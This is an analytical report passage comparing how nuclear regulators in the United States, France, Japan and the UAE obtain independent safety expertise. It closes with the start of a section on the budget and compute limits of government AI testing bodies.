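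The office's staff shrank less than its funding did, from 276 in 1982 to 178 in 2000. By 2015 it had risen to about 220, according to the NRC's summary of its research for that period. Between 2000 and 2015, Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds because it expected a wave of reactor applications, most of which never came. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes this history and was written for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a group that wants faster licensing. The money for research contracts was still lower in real terms in 2015 than in 2000.

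### How much research does a regulator need?

In 2000 the NRC asked a 17-member panel, chaired by former commissioner Kenneth Rogers, to review the office. The members came from utilities, universities, Congress, the Energy Department and groups critical of the industry. They did not seek consensus and published separate statements in 2001. Most thought the funding was too low. Ashok Thadani, the office's director, had a list of worthwhile projects he could not afford, which would have added $8 million to $12 million a year, or 17 to 26 percent, to his budget.

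David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that nobody could tell from the falling numbers whether the NRC was doing too little research without knowing how much it needed. He wrote that a graph of his nearly 70-year-old father's spending on hair care would show much the same decline, because his father had less hair. Lochbaum also found it hard to see what the research was for. Research reports cited other research reports, but the documents in which the NRC made its decisions rarely seemed to cite any of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists had itself relied on the government's semiscale tests in 1971.

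Robert Budnitz, who ran the office in 1979 and 1980, gave a counterexample. When cold emergency water hits the hot steel of a reactor vessel that is still under pressure, the vessel can crack, especially if years of neutron exposure have made the steel brittle. The office began studying this in 1980 over the objections of the licensing staff, who said they would not need the answer for some years but soon did. By 1982 or 1983 the NRC required the office to get a written request from a licensing office before starting anything new. It later dropped the rule, but such requests still accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the research in 2001 and more than three-quarters in 2015.

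Budnitz was defending his old office, but his example shows the weakness of doing research only on request. The licensing staff ask about the problems in front of them, so a research office that answers only their questions will be slow to find problems nobody has asked about.

The panel's evidence on expertise is harder to dismiss. Budnitz recalled that around 1980 the office had world-class specialists in almost every area of reactor safety, and said their number had fallen a good deal since. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Nuclear Control Institute, which worked against the spread of nuclear weapons, noted in 2001 that the agency no longer had its own experts on how containments perform or on gases that can burn inside them. One of those gases, hydrogen, had frightened the NRC's chairman when it collected in the reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979.

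The 1974 law that created the office had hardly changed in the meantime, which suggests that the law gave the regulator the right to be well informed, but annual budgets determined how far it could use that right. The losses took time to show because the staff could keep using codes and experimental records after the people who made them had left. For example, they could still use TRACE and MELCOR to check the BWRX-300's containment.

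### The facilities close

In 1986 the National Academies warned that the government was about to close its large test facilities. By 2001 the NRC's panel described the remaining facilities, particularly those at the national laboratories, as ageing, expensive to run and in some cases obsolete. Owners were shutting many facilities early to save money. The NRC had invested in one university reactor and planned to use it to study how reactor vessels become brittle. The announcement that the reactor would probably close surprised the agency. The numbers of university reactors and independent nuclear engineering departments had each fallen by about half since the mid-1980s.

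Rogers thought the loss mattered because of its effect on the codes. People who use a code every day are tempted to treat it as reality, he wrote, though it contains only the features its designers thought important. Only an experiment can show that the designers left out something that matters, as the first LOFT test did when the core cooled before the emergency pumps started.

The NRC responded partly by sharing the cost of experiments abroad. Its chairman, Richard Meserve, told the panel that $4 million spent this way had yielded results worth more than $50 million. But foreign partners welcomed the NRC only if it contributed money or people, so it could not simply replace its own spending with theirs. Their agreements also often restricted publication. Lyman complained that he had waited years for the results of a European programme that compared codes he used with measurements on spent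 fuel.

### Licensees pay for their regulator

Until 1990, general taxes paid for most of the NRC's budget. That year Congress required the agency to recover nearly all of it from the companies it licenses. The NRC bills companies for the time its staff spend on their applications and recovers most other costs, including research, through annual fees. Congress has since returned some costs to general taxes, such as writing rules for advanced reactors.

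Companies do not choose what their fees buy, which protects against a conflict of interest. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the fees go to the Treasury. A utility cannot withhold payment because it dislikes an experiment, or pay extra for one it wants.

A utility can still lobby for a smaller total. With about 103 reactors running in 2000, the research office's $42 million came to roughly $400,000 per reactor per year, enough for a utility to notice. Rogers, who had been an NRC commissioner for ten years, wrote of "continuing successful pressure by licensees" to cut research. But the fees cannot explain all of the decline. In constant prices, research funding fell by about 10 percent a year between 1982 and 1993, and taxpayers were paying for most of that time. From 1993 to 2000 it fell by about 14 percent a year.

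Several members of the NRC's panel wanted to change the arrangement. Theodore Marston of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utilities, proposed funding half of the research office from general taxes. Rogers suggested funding 10 to 15 percent of the whole agency that way. Lochbaum disagreed, because taxpayers had subsidised nuclear power for decades and he thought plant owners should pay for research on their own plants.

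In 2026 Longstreth and colleagues also recommended general funding, mainly to make applications cheaper. The idea therefore appeals to people who want a better-informed regulator and people who want a less expensive one. General funding would reduce the companies' influence over the budget, but leave the research office more exposed to whoever writes the federal budget.

### Sharing experiments with the utilities

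The NRC and the industry ran some large experiments together in the 1970s and early 1980s. From the mid-1980s the agency's lawyers worried that joint research would compromise its independence, and for about a decade the two sides mostly worked apart. According to Marston, they then spent years arguing over whose data were right.

In November 1997 the research office and EPRI signed an agreement to cooperate again. Under the agreement, they jointly identify missing data and can share the cost of collecting them. NRC staff must actively help run or monitor the work. Cooperation ends once the data are collected. The research office then passes them to the NRC's licensing staff, EPRI passes them to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, and each side decides separately what the data mean for safety.

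The industry members of the NRC's panel thought this was all the independence a regulator needed. David Helwig of Commonwealth Edison, a utility, called it "fundamentally flawed" to believe that the NRC had to do its own research before it could endorse a new technology. Marston pointed out that a utility would lose an enormous investment in an accident, so it also wanted the truth. He had a point about cost too, since EPRI's budget for nuclear research was nearly twice the NRC's, and paying two teams to run the same test is a poor use of a shrinking budget.

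Lyman answered that the people who design an experiment influence its result before anyone interprets it. His example was fuel cladding. The 17 percent limit on oxidation in the 1973 rule came from tests of the standard zirconium alloy. In 1992 a scientific journal reported that a Russian alloy containing niobium became brittle after much less oxidation. Westinghouse and Framatome, a French company, were selling cladding that also contained niobium, and the NRC approved their cladding without having noticed the article.

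When the question finally came up, the vendors replied that their alloys were different. They supplied supporting data, most of it confidential and none of it in their original applications. The NRC's licensing staff seemed satisfied, but its research office wanted to test samples itself. At public meetings in February 2001, both vendors were very reluctant to provide any. They may well have been right about their alloys, but the NRC could not check this independently without samples, and the 1997 agreement did not oblige anyone to provide them.

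Outsiders also had trouble getting access to EPRI's research. EPRI had kept NRC staff out of one of its research meetings, and Marston promised to reconsider. When a public library asked for an EPRI report that the NRC had cited, EPRI offered to sell it for tens of thousands of dollars.

The rule therefore protects the final decision better than the steps before it. John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, listed three ways for the agency to verify shared results: repeat the test, run a separate code, or send its own experts to the experiment to review it in detail. The third is the cheapest, but it requires people who can recognise a badly designed test. Marston agreed that the whole arrangement depended on such people.

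### Laboratories with other customers

The national laboratories work for the NRC, and also for companies directly and for the Energy Department, which pays them to help companies develop reactors. The Atomic Energy Act requires anyone seeking an NRC contract to disclose relationships that might bias the work, and the NRC normally may not sign if contract conditions cannot mitigate the conflict. Since 2005 the law has let the NRC use the Energy Department and its laboratories despite such a conflict, as long as it can justify doing so.

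Congress made the exception because the agency may have no one else to ask. Rogers had explained in the NRC's 2001 report that, as the number of specialists fell, the best adviser on a subject was sometimes also the only person who could do the research, and that NRC money might be all that kept that person in the field. A disclosure rule works well when the agency can turn to someone without a conflict.

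Marston thought no type of contractor was automatically objective and wanted the NRC to hire more private firms, as EPRI did. Lyman replied that private firms earned most of their income from the industry, which made them much more vulnerable than the laboratories. He added that the Nuclear Energy Institute could usually find a contractor to support whatever position it took.

Some nuclear plants have a smaller containment that relies on stored ice to condense steam. The NRC paid Sandia National Laboratories to study them, and Sandia found that burning hydrogen was much more likely to break these containments early than the large ones at other plants. The owners' risk studies had implied the opposite. One owner, Duke Power, disputed Sandia's result with confidential studies, and the NRC no longer had the experts to settle the argument.

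Lyman, a critic, also alleged that there were signs the research office's staff had pressed Sandia to soften its findings and had tried to delay the report, which came out after a congressional office asked for it. If he was right, Sandia stood up to a utility well enough, but the regulator that was paying it interfered with its work.

### Slow and expensive

Utilities also had complaints about the NRC, and in 1994 several of them hired the consultants Towers Perrin to assess it. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the consultants concluded that the agency's official rules kept plants safe but that its inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees they surveyed, 41 percent reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. The companies had paid for the study, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors had no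 clear idea of how to concentrate on the issues that mattered most for safety. In 1997 Congress's auditors criticized the NRC for almost the opposite, letting some plants' safety problems go uncorrected.

Delay is expensive because a company has to borrow money for years before the plant earns anything. Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania received its construction permit in 1970 and its operating licence in 1976. The second reactor on the site received its permit in 1974 and its licence in 1987. Construction took up much of that time, and some of the delay came from new requirements after Three Mile Island, which are hard to call unreasonable.

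On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its rules and speed up its reviews. New reactor designs were to get a decision within 18 months, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), and critics said the administration was reducing the agency's independence. The order was one of four on nuclear power that Trump signed that month. E&E News' *NRC seeks new path from safety review to reactor license* reported that they accompanied a goal of quadrupling nuclear power by 2050.

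By September 2026 the rewriting covered 47 regulations, in 27 rulemakings, and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. The letter's signatories, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, are the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that set the agency's budget. They asked for every formal dissent by NRC staff, every letter from the ACRS about the changes, and a list of any inspections the agency had postponed to make time for the work.

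The Clinch River review does not show whether reviews needed to be faster. It finished within the new limit under the existing rules, but it drew on an approval from years earlier, an advantage that companies with less familiar designs may not have. Congress asked in 2019 for a separate, optional set of rules covering a wider range of reactor types, and these took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

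Longstreth and colleagues supported faster reviews and saw signs that earlier reforms were working, but they advised narrow changes. This was because reorganising an agency slows it down while its staff and the companies it regulates learn the new arrangements, and because a loss of public confidence could harm the industry more than a slow review.

### Five hundred fewer people

The NRC had fewer than 3,000 staff in July 2024, and by June 2026 that number had fallen by about 500, or about one-sixth. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, attributed most of the loss to voluntary retirements.

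Congress had anticipated the problem in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more and give bonuses. In the two years that followed, the NRC awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and did not use the other two powers. Its officials told GAO that they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a planning tool that would identify which skills were missing. The agency had postponed the tool several times and then planned to have it by the end of 2026, so in the meantime it could not be very confident about whom it most needed to replace.

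The number alone does not show how much knowledge the agency lost. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* (Wilkinson, 2026) quoted him and reported that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. GAO (2026) had already found that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations marked as priorities a year earlier. GAO listed licensing advanced reactors and having enough knowledgeable staff to review the applications among the most urgent matters.

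The reorganisation kept the Office of Research, which the commissioners could not have abolished without Congress because the 1974 Act created it. In a 2025 letter, the NRC had said it expected no compulsory redundancies and would rely on departures and reassignments. Some research staff were already on paid leave after agreeing to resign. By mid-2026 the office had a new director and two research divisions instead of three, because the NRC had merged engineering and risk analysis. The NRC says the office still maintains the accident codes, runs the international programmes that share them, and works with EPRI and the laboratories.

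The office also now has a third division, which trains the whole agency. It runs an 18-month apprenticeship for new regulators and a programme for passing on what experienced staff know. This work is useful and timely, but it means that more of the office's staff now teach existing knowledge, so the total number of staff overstates how many are doing research.

### Using the Energy Department's tests

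The NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the Energy Department and the military can authorise their own demonstration reactors (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). The order of May 2025 required the NRC to create a faster route to a commercial licence for designs that had gone through either of their programmes. The agency proposed a rule in April 2026 and finished it on 22 October, and it was due to take effect about the end of November.

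Under the rule, an applicant may support its safety case with analyses and test data from an Energy Department or military demonstration. It must still show that the plant meets the NRC's requirements and identify any difference from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety, such as a design change or a site with different hazards, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). In April, the NRC (2026) quoted Jeremy Bowen, who runs its new Office of Advanced Reactors, as saying that the agency aimed to "build on that work, not repeat it".

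Supporters included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and two reactor developers, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. Wilkinson reported that they called the traditional route slow and expensive. It would also be odd for the government to test a reactor and then ignore the results. Reviewers lack data on unusual design features, such as the pumpless circulation at Clinch River. A demonstration that measured such behaviour would let the NRC check its codes against real data, which has been harder since the old facilities closed.

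But a demonstration shows much less about accidents. If a serious accident happens on average λ times per reactor per year, the chance of seeing none in T years of operation is

e^(−λT)

and this falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. So T years without an accident rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only accident rates higher than 3/T. Ten demonstration reactors that each run for two years without trouble give 20 reactor-years, which rules out rates above 0.15 a year, or about one accident every seven years. To support a claim of one in 10,000 years this way, the ten reactors would have to run for 3,000 years each. "It ran safely" therefore leaves the main question to calculation, as before, and someone has to check the calculation.

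It also matters whether the NRC reuses another agency's measurement of a temperature or its judgement that the temperature was safe. In the final rule the NRC described its purpose as making direct use of earlier "authorizations", which are judgements. The executive order goes further, since by the NRC's (2026) summary in the proposal, reviews of these designs should focus solely on risks from the new commercial use and should not revisit risks the other agencies have already addressed.

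The NRC wrote in the final rule that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review", and that it had not delegated its decisions to anyone. After receiving comments on the proposal, it added a subsection confirming that safety standards stay the same. Its assurance of independent review is compatible with the order only if NRC staff can decide for themselves whether the Energy Department has dealt with a risk. If they may not reopen a question that the department considers closed, the review will be independent only on the remaining questions.

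The NRC received 136 separate comments. The sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, Oregon's energy department and New York's energy research authority. Wilkinson wrote that critics feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, and were concerned that the other agencies accept different levels of risk and have different containment requirements. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups opposed to nuclear power, joined others in arguing that the faster route conflicts with the Atomic Energy Act and with the 1974 Act that created the NRC.

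The Energy Department is promoting these reactors. It set out to have several of them running by 4 July 2026, and the companies build them at their own expense. Data from such a programme are state data in a weaker sense than LOFT's were. The NRC paid for LOFT to see how badly things could go, whereas in a demonstration both the company running the reactor and the department supervising it hope it will work.

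An organisation that promotes nuclear power can still produce unwelcome data, as the AEC did with its semiscale tests. But under the 2026 rule, an applicant chooses which results to rely on, and the NRC has to ask to find out which ones the applicant left out.

The NRC has not always obtained the research material it requested, despite its rights under the 1974 Act. Around 2000, the Energy Department was sponsoring a plan to burn plutonium from dismantled weapons in Duke Power's reactors. The NRC's research office asked the department for samples of the irradiated test fuel so that Argonne could examine them independently. According to Lyman's account in the NRC's panel report, the department refused and implied that the tests would only duplicate work already done.

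Some commenters in 2026 worried that data from military or Energy Department projects might be classified. NRC reviewers with security clearances could read classified data, but the state energy offices and citizens' groups that question a plant at its public hearing mostly could not.

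## Other countries: France, Japan and states that import reactors

France, like the United States, built reactors for a weapons programme before it had a nuclear regulator, so it is a fair test of whether a state origin is enough to make regulators independent. The government set up its atomic energy commission, the CEA, in 1945. In 1976 it created a safety institute, the IPSN, within the CEA, so the country's safety experts worked for the organisation developing the technology. The American AEC had the same arrangement until 1974. France kept its version until 2002, when the IPSN merged with the government's radiation protection office to form a separate institute, the IRSN, according to the record of a committee debate in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

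The French state was also closer to its nuclear companies than the American state was. It owns EDF, which runs every French nuclear power station. Most of EDF's reactors are based on a Westinghouse design that French industry built under licence, so French officials were regulating a technology their own state had only partly invented.

### Experts in one body, decisions in another

The IRSN became a well-known example of a technical support organisation, a body of experts that carries out assessments for a licensing authority but is not part of it. Operators such as EDF submitted their safety cases to the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), which passed about 300 files a year to the IRSN. The institute's specialists assessed them, drawing on their own research, and the ASN then made the decisions. The two bodies were in constant contact, but neither worked for the other. The French Senate's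 summary of the reform, *Adapter la sûreté nucléaire aux enjeux de notre décennie* (2024), credits this system with an international reputation for technical quality and independence.

The IRSN had about 1,600 employees and the ASN about 500, so most of the French regulators' expertise was in a different organisation from the people who signed the licences.

Some support organisations also serve power plants, as West and colleagues point out. They contrast these with their own employer, the NRC's Office of Research, which is inside the regulator, does no commercial work and starts no research without the consent of the commissioners or the regulatory staff. An outside body may be freer to choose its research questions, but it may also have customers. The IRSN had a business in dosimeters, the badges that measure a worker's exposure to radiation. It also shared a tool with the companies whose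 work it assessed. CATHARE, the main French code for loss-of-coolant accidents, is a joint project of the institute, the CEA, EDF and the reactor vendor Framatome.

### The merger of 2025

Early in 2023 the government unexpectedly proposed merging the two bodies through an amendment to a bill on speeding up nuclear construction. The lower house rejected it. Parliament's office for science and technology then studied the question, and in December the government introduced a separate bill, which passed in April 2024. According to its full title in Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (2024), the law is meant to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry.

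That revival meant a lot of work for the regulators. EDF wanted to run its existing reactors past 50 or even 60 years, the government planned six new large ones with eight more under study, and start-ups were designing small reactors. Supporters of the merger argued that the ASN and the IRSN did not always have the same priorities, and that friction between them was delaying decisions. Specialists were scarce, and the two organisations were competing for them. Each also had its own crisis centre, so in an emergency the people calculating where radioactivity would go worked for a different body from the people advising on how to protect the public.

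Another supposed benefit is more doubtful. The Sénat summary lists it as an advantage that the new authority would speak with one voice, since separate statements had confused the public in the past. This is hard to reconcile with the summary's argument, a page later, that people trust a safety system when they can see its internal debates and that confident assertions do not reassure them.

The trade union federation CGT objected that the people who assess a risk should not be under the control of those who decide what to do about it. The senators supported the merger but shared some of this worry. An authority has to consider the electricity supply as well as safety, and its experts might bend their conclusions towards the decision their managers wanted. Managers might also simply adopt whatever the experts advised. Research was also a problem, because the IRSN had run many of its experiments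 in partnership with industry, and the new authority would be signing contracts with companies it inspected.

Much of the argument in parliament was about which files would have expert assessment kept separate from the decision. The government's bill required this only for files that went to the authority's five commissioners, about 30 a year. It did not cover the other 270 or so, including approvals to restart a reactor. The Sénat extended the separation to all files that needed expert assessment and required different people to be responsible for the assessment and the decision. The final law kept the distinction between expert staff and decision-making staff, with some redrafting of its scope. It also requires the authority to publish its experts' findings, gives legal standing to its panels of outside specialists, and creates an ethics committee.

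These safeguards are stronger than anything the AEC's advisers had in 1956. But the experts and the decision-makers now have the same employer, which controls their budgets and promotions. Publication would expose a manager who ignored an expert's finding, but not an expert who softened the finding before writing it down.

The merged authority, the ASNR, started work on 1 January 2025, and its duties include supervision, expertise and research (ASNR, *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection*, 2025). According to a later Assemblée nationale report, it took in about 1,600 of the institute's staff and the 500 from the ASN. The dosimeter business, with about 40 people, went to the CEA, and about 140 experts on military installations and on security went to the defence ministry. The Sénat noted that some staff had left before the reform passed because of uncertainty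 about it.

The ASNR has continued research so far. In November 2026 it opened new test facilities at Cadarache, in the south of France, to study passive safety systems, which cool a reactor without pumps, according to World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026). Clinch River's reviewers had little operating data on such systems, and the ASNR wants its own data to assess small reactors independently. The IRSN had presumably planned the work before the merger, though. Despite its large staff, the ASNR also seeks outside expertise. In October it invited bids from independent consultants to examine EDF's environmental study for two new reactors at Gravelines, on the Channel coast, as La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) reported.

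### Japan before 2011

Japan had many of the same elements. The government had promoted nuclear power since the 1950s, and its research institute at Tokai had run large experiments on loss-of-coolant accidents since the 1970s. In October 2003, as part of an administrative reform, the government founded a support organisation, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), to check the utilities' own inspections, according to the nuclear encyclopedia ATOMICA (2014). JNES had a staff of about 400 and also inspected plants, analysed accidents and did research.

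The regulator it supported, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator*. METI also supervised the electricity companies. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office wrote the safety guidelines.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament voted unanimously to set up a ten-member commission independent of the government and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The commission interviewed 1,167 people for a total of more than 900 hours and published its findings in 2012, along with a digest (国会事故調, *ダイジェスト版*).

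The commission found that the regulators had less expertise than the utilities. TEPCO used its better information, often through the industry's federation, to press them to delay or soften new rules. The regulators gave way partly because they knew less, but also because NISA was part of METI and because stricter rules might have encouraged lawsuits over plants they had already declared safe. The commission called this a "reversed relationship", in which the companies had captured the officials who were supposed to control them.

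According to its account of the tsunami risk, however, NISA and TEPCO both understood by 2006 that a wave higher than the plant's ground level would cut off all its electricity, and that a wave higher than the civil engineers' official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core. The regulator was therefore as well informed as the company about the consequences of a large wave. NISA also knew that TEPCO was putting off a response, but gave it no clear instruction.

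NISA knew less about how likely such a wave was. It knew enough to demand an answer from TEPCO, but not enough to work one out itself. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO gave NISA that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The commission's other examples are also mostly about officials who did not use what they knew:

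- In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power. The companies it was regulating had drafted the reasoning at its request.
- After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC made American plants keep equipment and train staff for a total loss of power. NISA learned of this and did not pass it on to the utilities. The parliamentary commission thought that doing so might have prevented the accident.
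- In 2006 NISA told utilities to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO had promised its final report by June 2009, but the date slipped inside the company to January 2016, and it did no strengthening work on the three reactors that later melted. NISA treated the check as voluntary.

JNES's own experts could disagree with TEPCO. After the accident, TEPCO blamed the tsunami and reported hardly any earthquake damage to important equipment. JNES's calculations left open the possibility that the earthquake had caused a small coolant leak in the first reactor. The commission, which had no plants of its own to defend, relied on these calculations when it refused to rule out such a leak. Later investigations have mostly supported TEPCO's account on this point.

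### The same experts under a new regulator

In September 2012 the government replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), outside METI. The parliamentary commission had asked for a regulator independent of the ministry promoting nuclear power, the utilities and politicians, and for a rule against staff returning to their old ministries. It also warned that new names and people would not be enough.

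On 1 March 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES "to enhance the new agency's overall expertise", as the NRA put it. The merger added 384 people and raised the total to around 1,000, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014). Japan thus merged its experts into its licensing authority more than ten years before France did. The French government wanted faster decisions, while in Japan the Fukushima accident had shown how much a regulator is weakened by having no experts of its own.

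The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent 17 experts to review the NRA for the first time in January 2016, a little over three years after it was set up. They found that it had demonstrated independence and transparency, which R&D World described as lacking before the disaster, but that it still needed better inspections and more competent staff. They also found that the law on inspecting plants had hardly changed.

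### Reviewing somebody else's reactor

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) adopted a nuclear policy in 2008, when it had no reactors. In December 2009 its government-owned developer, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), chose the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast. ENEC applied for a construction licence a year later. The new Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) took 18 months to review the 9,000-page safety analysis and granted the licence in 2012, as Nuclear Engineering International reported that September.

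FANR borrowed from South Korea's regulator, the Korean Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS). KINS had approved the design's preliminary safety analysis in 2008, and two reactors of the same type, Shin Kori 3 and 4, were already going up in Korea. FANR took each part of ENEC's application and asked whether it met four conditions:

1. The documentation was complete.
2. The Korean requirements met FANR's own.
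3. The technical basis for the Korean judgement was clear and acceptable.
4. Nothing had changed from the Korean plant that was likely to matter much for safety.

If a part met all four, FANR could rely on the Korean evaluation. Otherwise it did its own review in depth.

The last condition excluded more than it might seem to, because Barakah differed from the Korean plant in several ways. The Gulf is warmer than the seas around Korea, so Barakah needed a larger condenser. The UAE wanted walls thick enough to withstand the impact of a large airliner. Its grid runs at 50 hertz and Korea's at 60, so the main turbine turns at 1,500 revolutions a minute instead of 1,800, and the pumps that push water through the core have different specifications. The change to the pumps could matter in an accident, since the early cooling in LOFT's first tests depended on such pumps still turning. Slides by FANR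 list departures from the Korean plant, and changes made for local conditions, among the main subjects of its review.

About 200 people worked on the review, many of them for foreign contractors, which were France's IRSN, the German and Finnish support organisations GRS and VTT, and two American firms that also worked for the NRC. FANR's first director general, William Travers, had previously been the NRC's most senior staff official. The reactor design was derived from one by the American vendor Combustion Engineering. The UAE, which had no nuclear history, had hired people whose training other governments had paid for over half a century.

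The reviewers sent 1,600 requests for information to ENEC and another 1,100 to the Korean regulator, which had no duty under UAE law to answer. They found issues that the Korean approval had not settled. The section on severe accidents had gaps in its data and in the validation of its computer codes. FANR also judged that the reference plant's figures for how equipment would respond to an earthquake were insufficient, and promised to check certain valves and supports during construction.

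The Korean approval predated the Fukushima accident, which happened a few months into FANR's review. The plans for Barakah then changed to include batteries that would last 16 hours instead of eight and enough fuel on site for 24 hours instead of eight. If FANR had simply accepted the 2008 evaluation, it would have relied on assumptions that the accident had discredited.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how independent the whole review was, because FANR published only the executive summary of its 2,500-page evaluation, which did not give the share of the application it had examined for itself. FANR also granted the licence while the severe-accident questions were still open, as the NRC did with some questions at Clinch River, because the plant would still need an operating licence. According to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*, FANR reviewed a 14,000-page application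 for the operating licence, asked for about 2,000 more pieces of information and carried out more than 185 inspections. A regulator with no laboratories depends least on others when it carries out inspections, since it can send its own people to check whether the plant matches the documents.

### What varies with independence

| | France since 2025 | Japan before 2012 | UAE, construction review |
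|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the safety data? | Mostly EDF and vendors, with some from the ASNR | Mostly the utilities, with some from JNES | The Korean vendor |
| Who owns the test facilities? | The state, partly through the ASNR | The state, largely outside the regulator, and industry | Other countries |
| Who owns the calculation tools? | State bodies and industry, some jointly | JNES and the utilities had their own | The vendor and foreign contractors |
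| Who employs and pays the experts? | The ASNR | JNES and a ministry agency | FANR, partly by contract |
| Can the regulator compel access? | Yes, through licensing | Yes, but it often left action to the utilities | Yes from ENEC, no from Korea |

The idea that regulators get their expertise from state programmes fits these cases badly. Japan had state laboratories and decades of experience, and its regulator was the weakest of the three. Japanese companies had been building reactors for decades by 2011, so Japan was not simply an importer, even though General Electric designed the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The UAE started with much less, yet its regulator, FANR, found problems in a design that the regulator in the design's home country had approved. The UAE does show that a newcomer can hire expertise only after some government has built it up.

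Separation from the promoters matches the differences best. Japan comes closest to a controlled comparison, because JNES's experts worked first for NISA, a regulator inside METI that the parliamentary commission found the companies had captured, and then for the NRA, a regulator outside METI that IAEA reviewers found independent. But IAEA reviewers had also called NISA effectively independent of METI's energy agency in 2007, so their approval of the NRA is weaker evidence than the commission's findings about NISA. The three meltdowns at Fukushima had also changed the law, the politics and what the public would tolerate, and any of these changes might have made the old agency firmer too. France is less useful as evidence because, although its system had a good reputation for independence after the experts left the CEA, much of their expertise came from the CEA.

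Money mattered more for expertise than for independence. Money let the UAE assemble 200 reviewers within a few years of deciding to build a nuclear industry. The French senators complained that the government had not taken pay and staffing seriously enough, and thought the merger could not make up for that. But money did not secure independence in Japan, where the regulator let TEPCO miss deadlines while the country was already paying about 400 people at JNES.

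Differences in legal access to the companies are too small to explain much, since each regulator could refuse a licence. NISA's problem was that it did not use this power. Access to a foreign supplier can also depend on the interests of the supplier's government. KEPCO is majority state-owned, and Barakah was South Korea's first export of a nuclear power station, so the Korean government had strong reasons to want FANR's 1,100 questions answered and to want the answers to be reassuring.

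## AI testing by governments, 2023 to December 2026

Governments paid for much of the early research on AI, but they never built the technology themselves the way they had built reactors. In the late 1950s the US Navy funded the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple patterns, and from the 1960s the Defense Department supported the first large AI laboratories at American universities. The work was open and cheap, and as late as 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest with a neural network trained in less than a week on two graphics chips made for video games. Google bought their company the following year.

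Over the next decade, developers learned that such networks kept improving with more training data and computing power, which few organisations except large companies could afford. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. An engineer who wants to learn how to train a frontier model now goes to a company, whereas in 1946 Westinghouse had to send its engineers to a government laboratory to learn about reactors.

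### What ten million dollars buys

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The largest they found, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips. El Capitan, which the US government uses mainly for nuclear weapons calculations, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. Companies have since built larger machines.

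The government's AI testers have far smaller means, and El Capitan does not belong to them. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). An advanced AI chip rents for roughly $3 an hour, so CAISSI's whole budget would pay for about 380 chips for a year, about 1/500 of the number in Colossus, with nothing left for salaries.

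Testing a model takes much less computing than training one, so the gap limits CAISI less than it might seem to. CAISI can afford to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but not to train large models to find out how dangerous behaviour arises. Even in 2015, a lean year, the NRC's research office had five times CAISI's budget to spend on projects.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

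The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not cover other frontier AI developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

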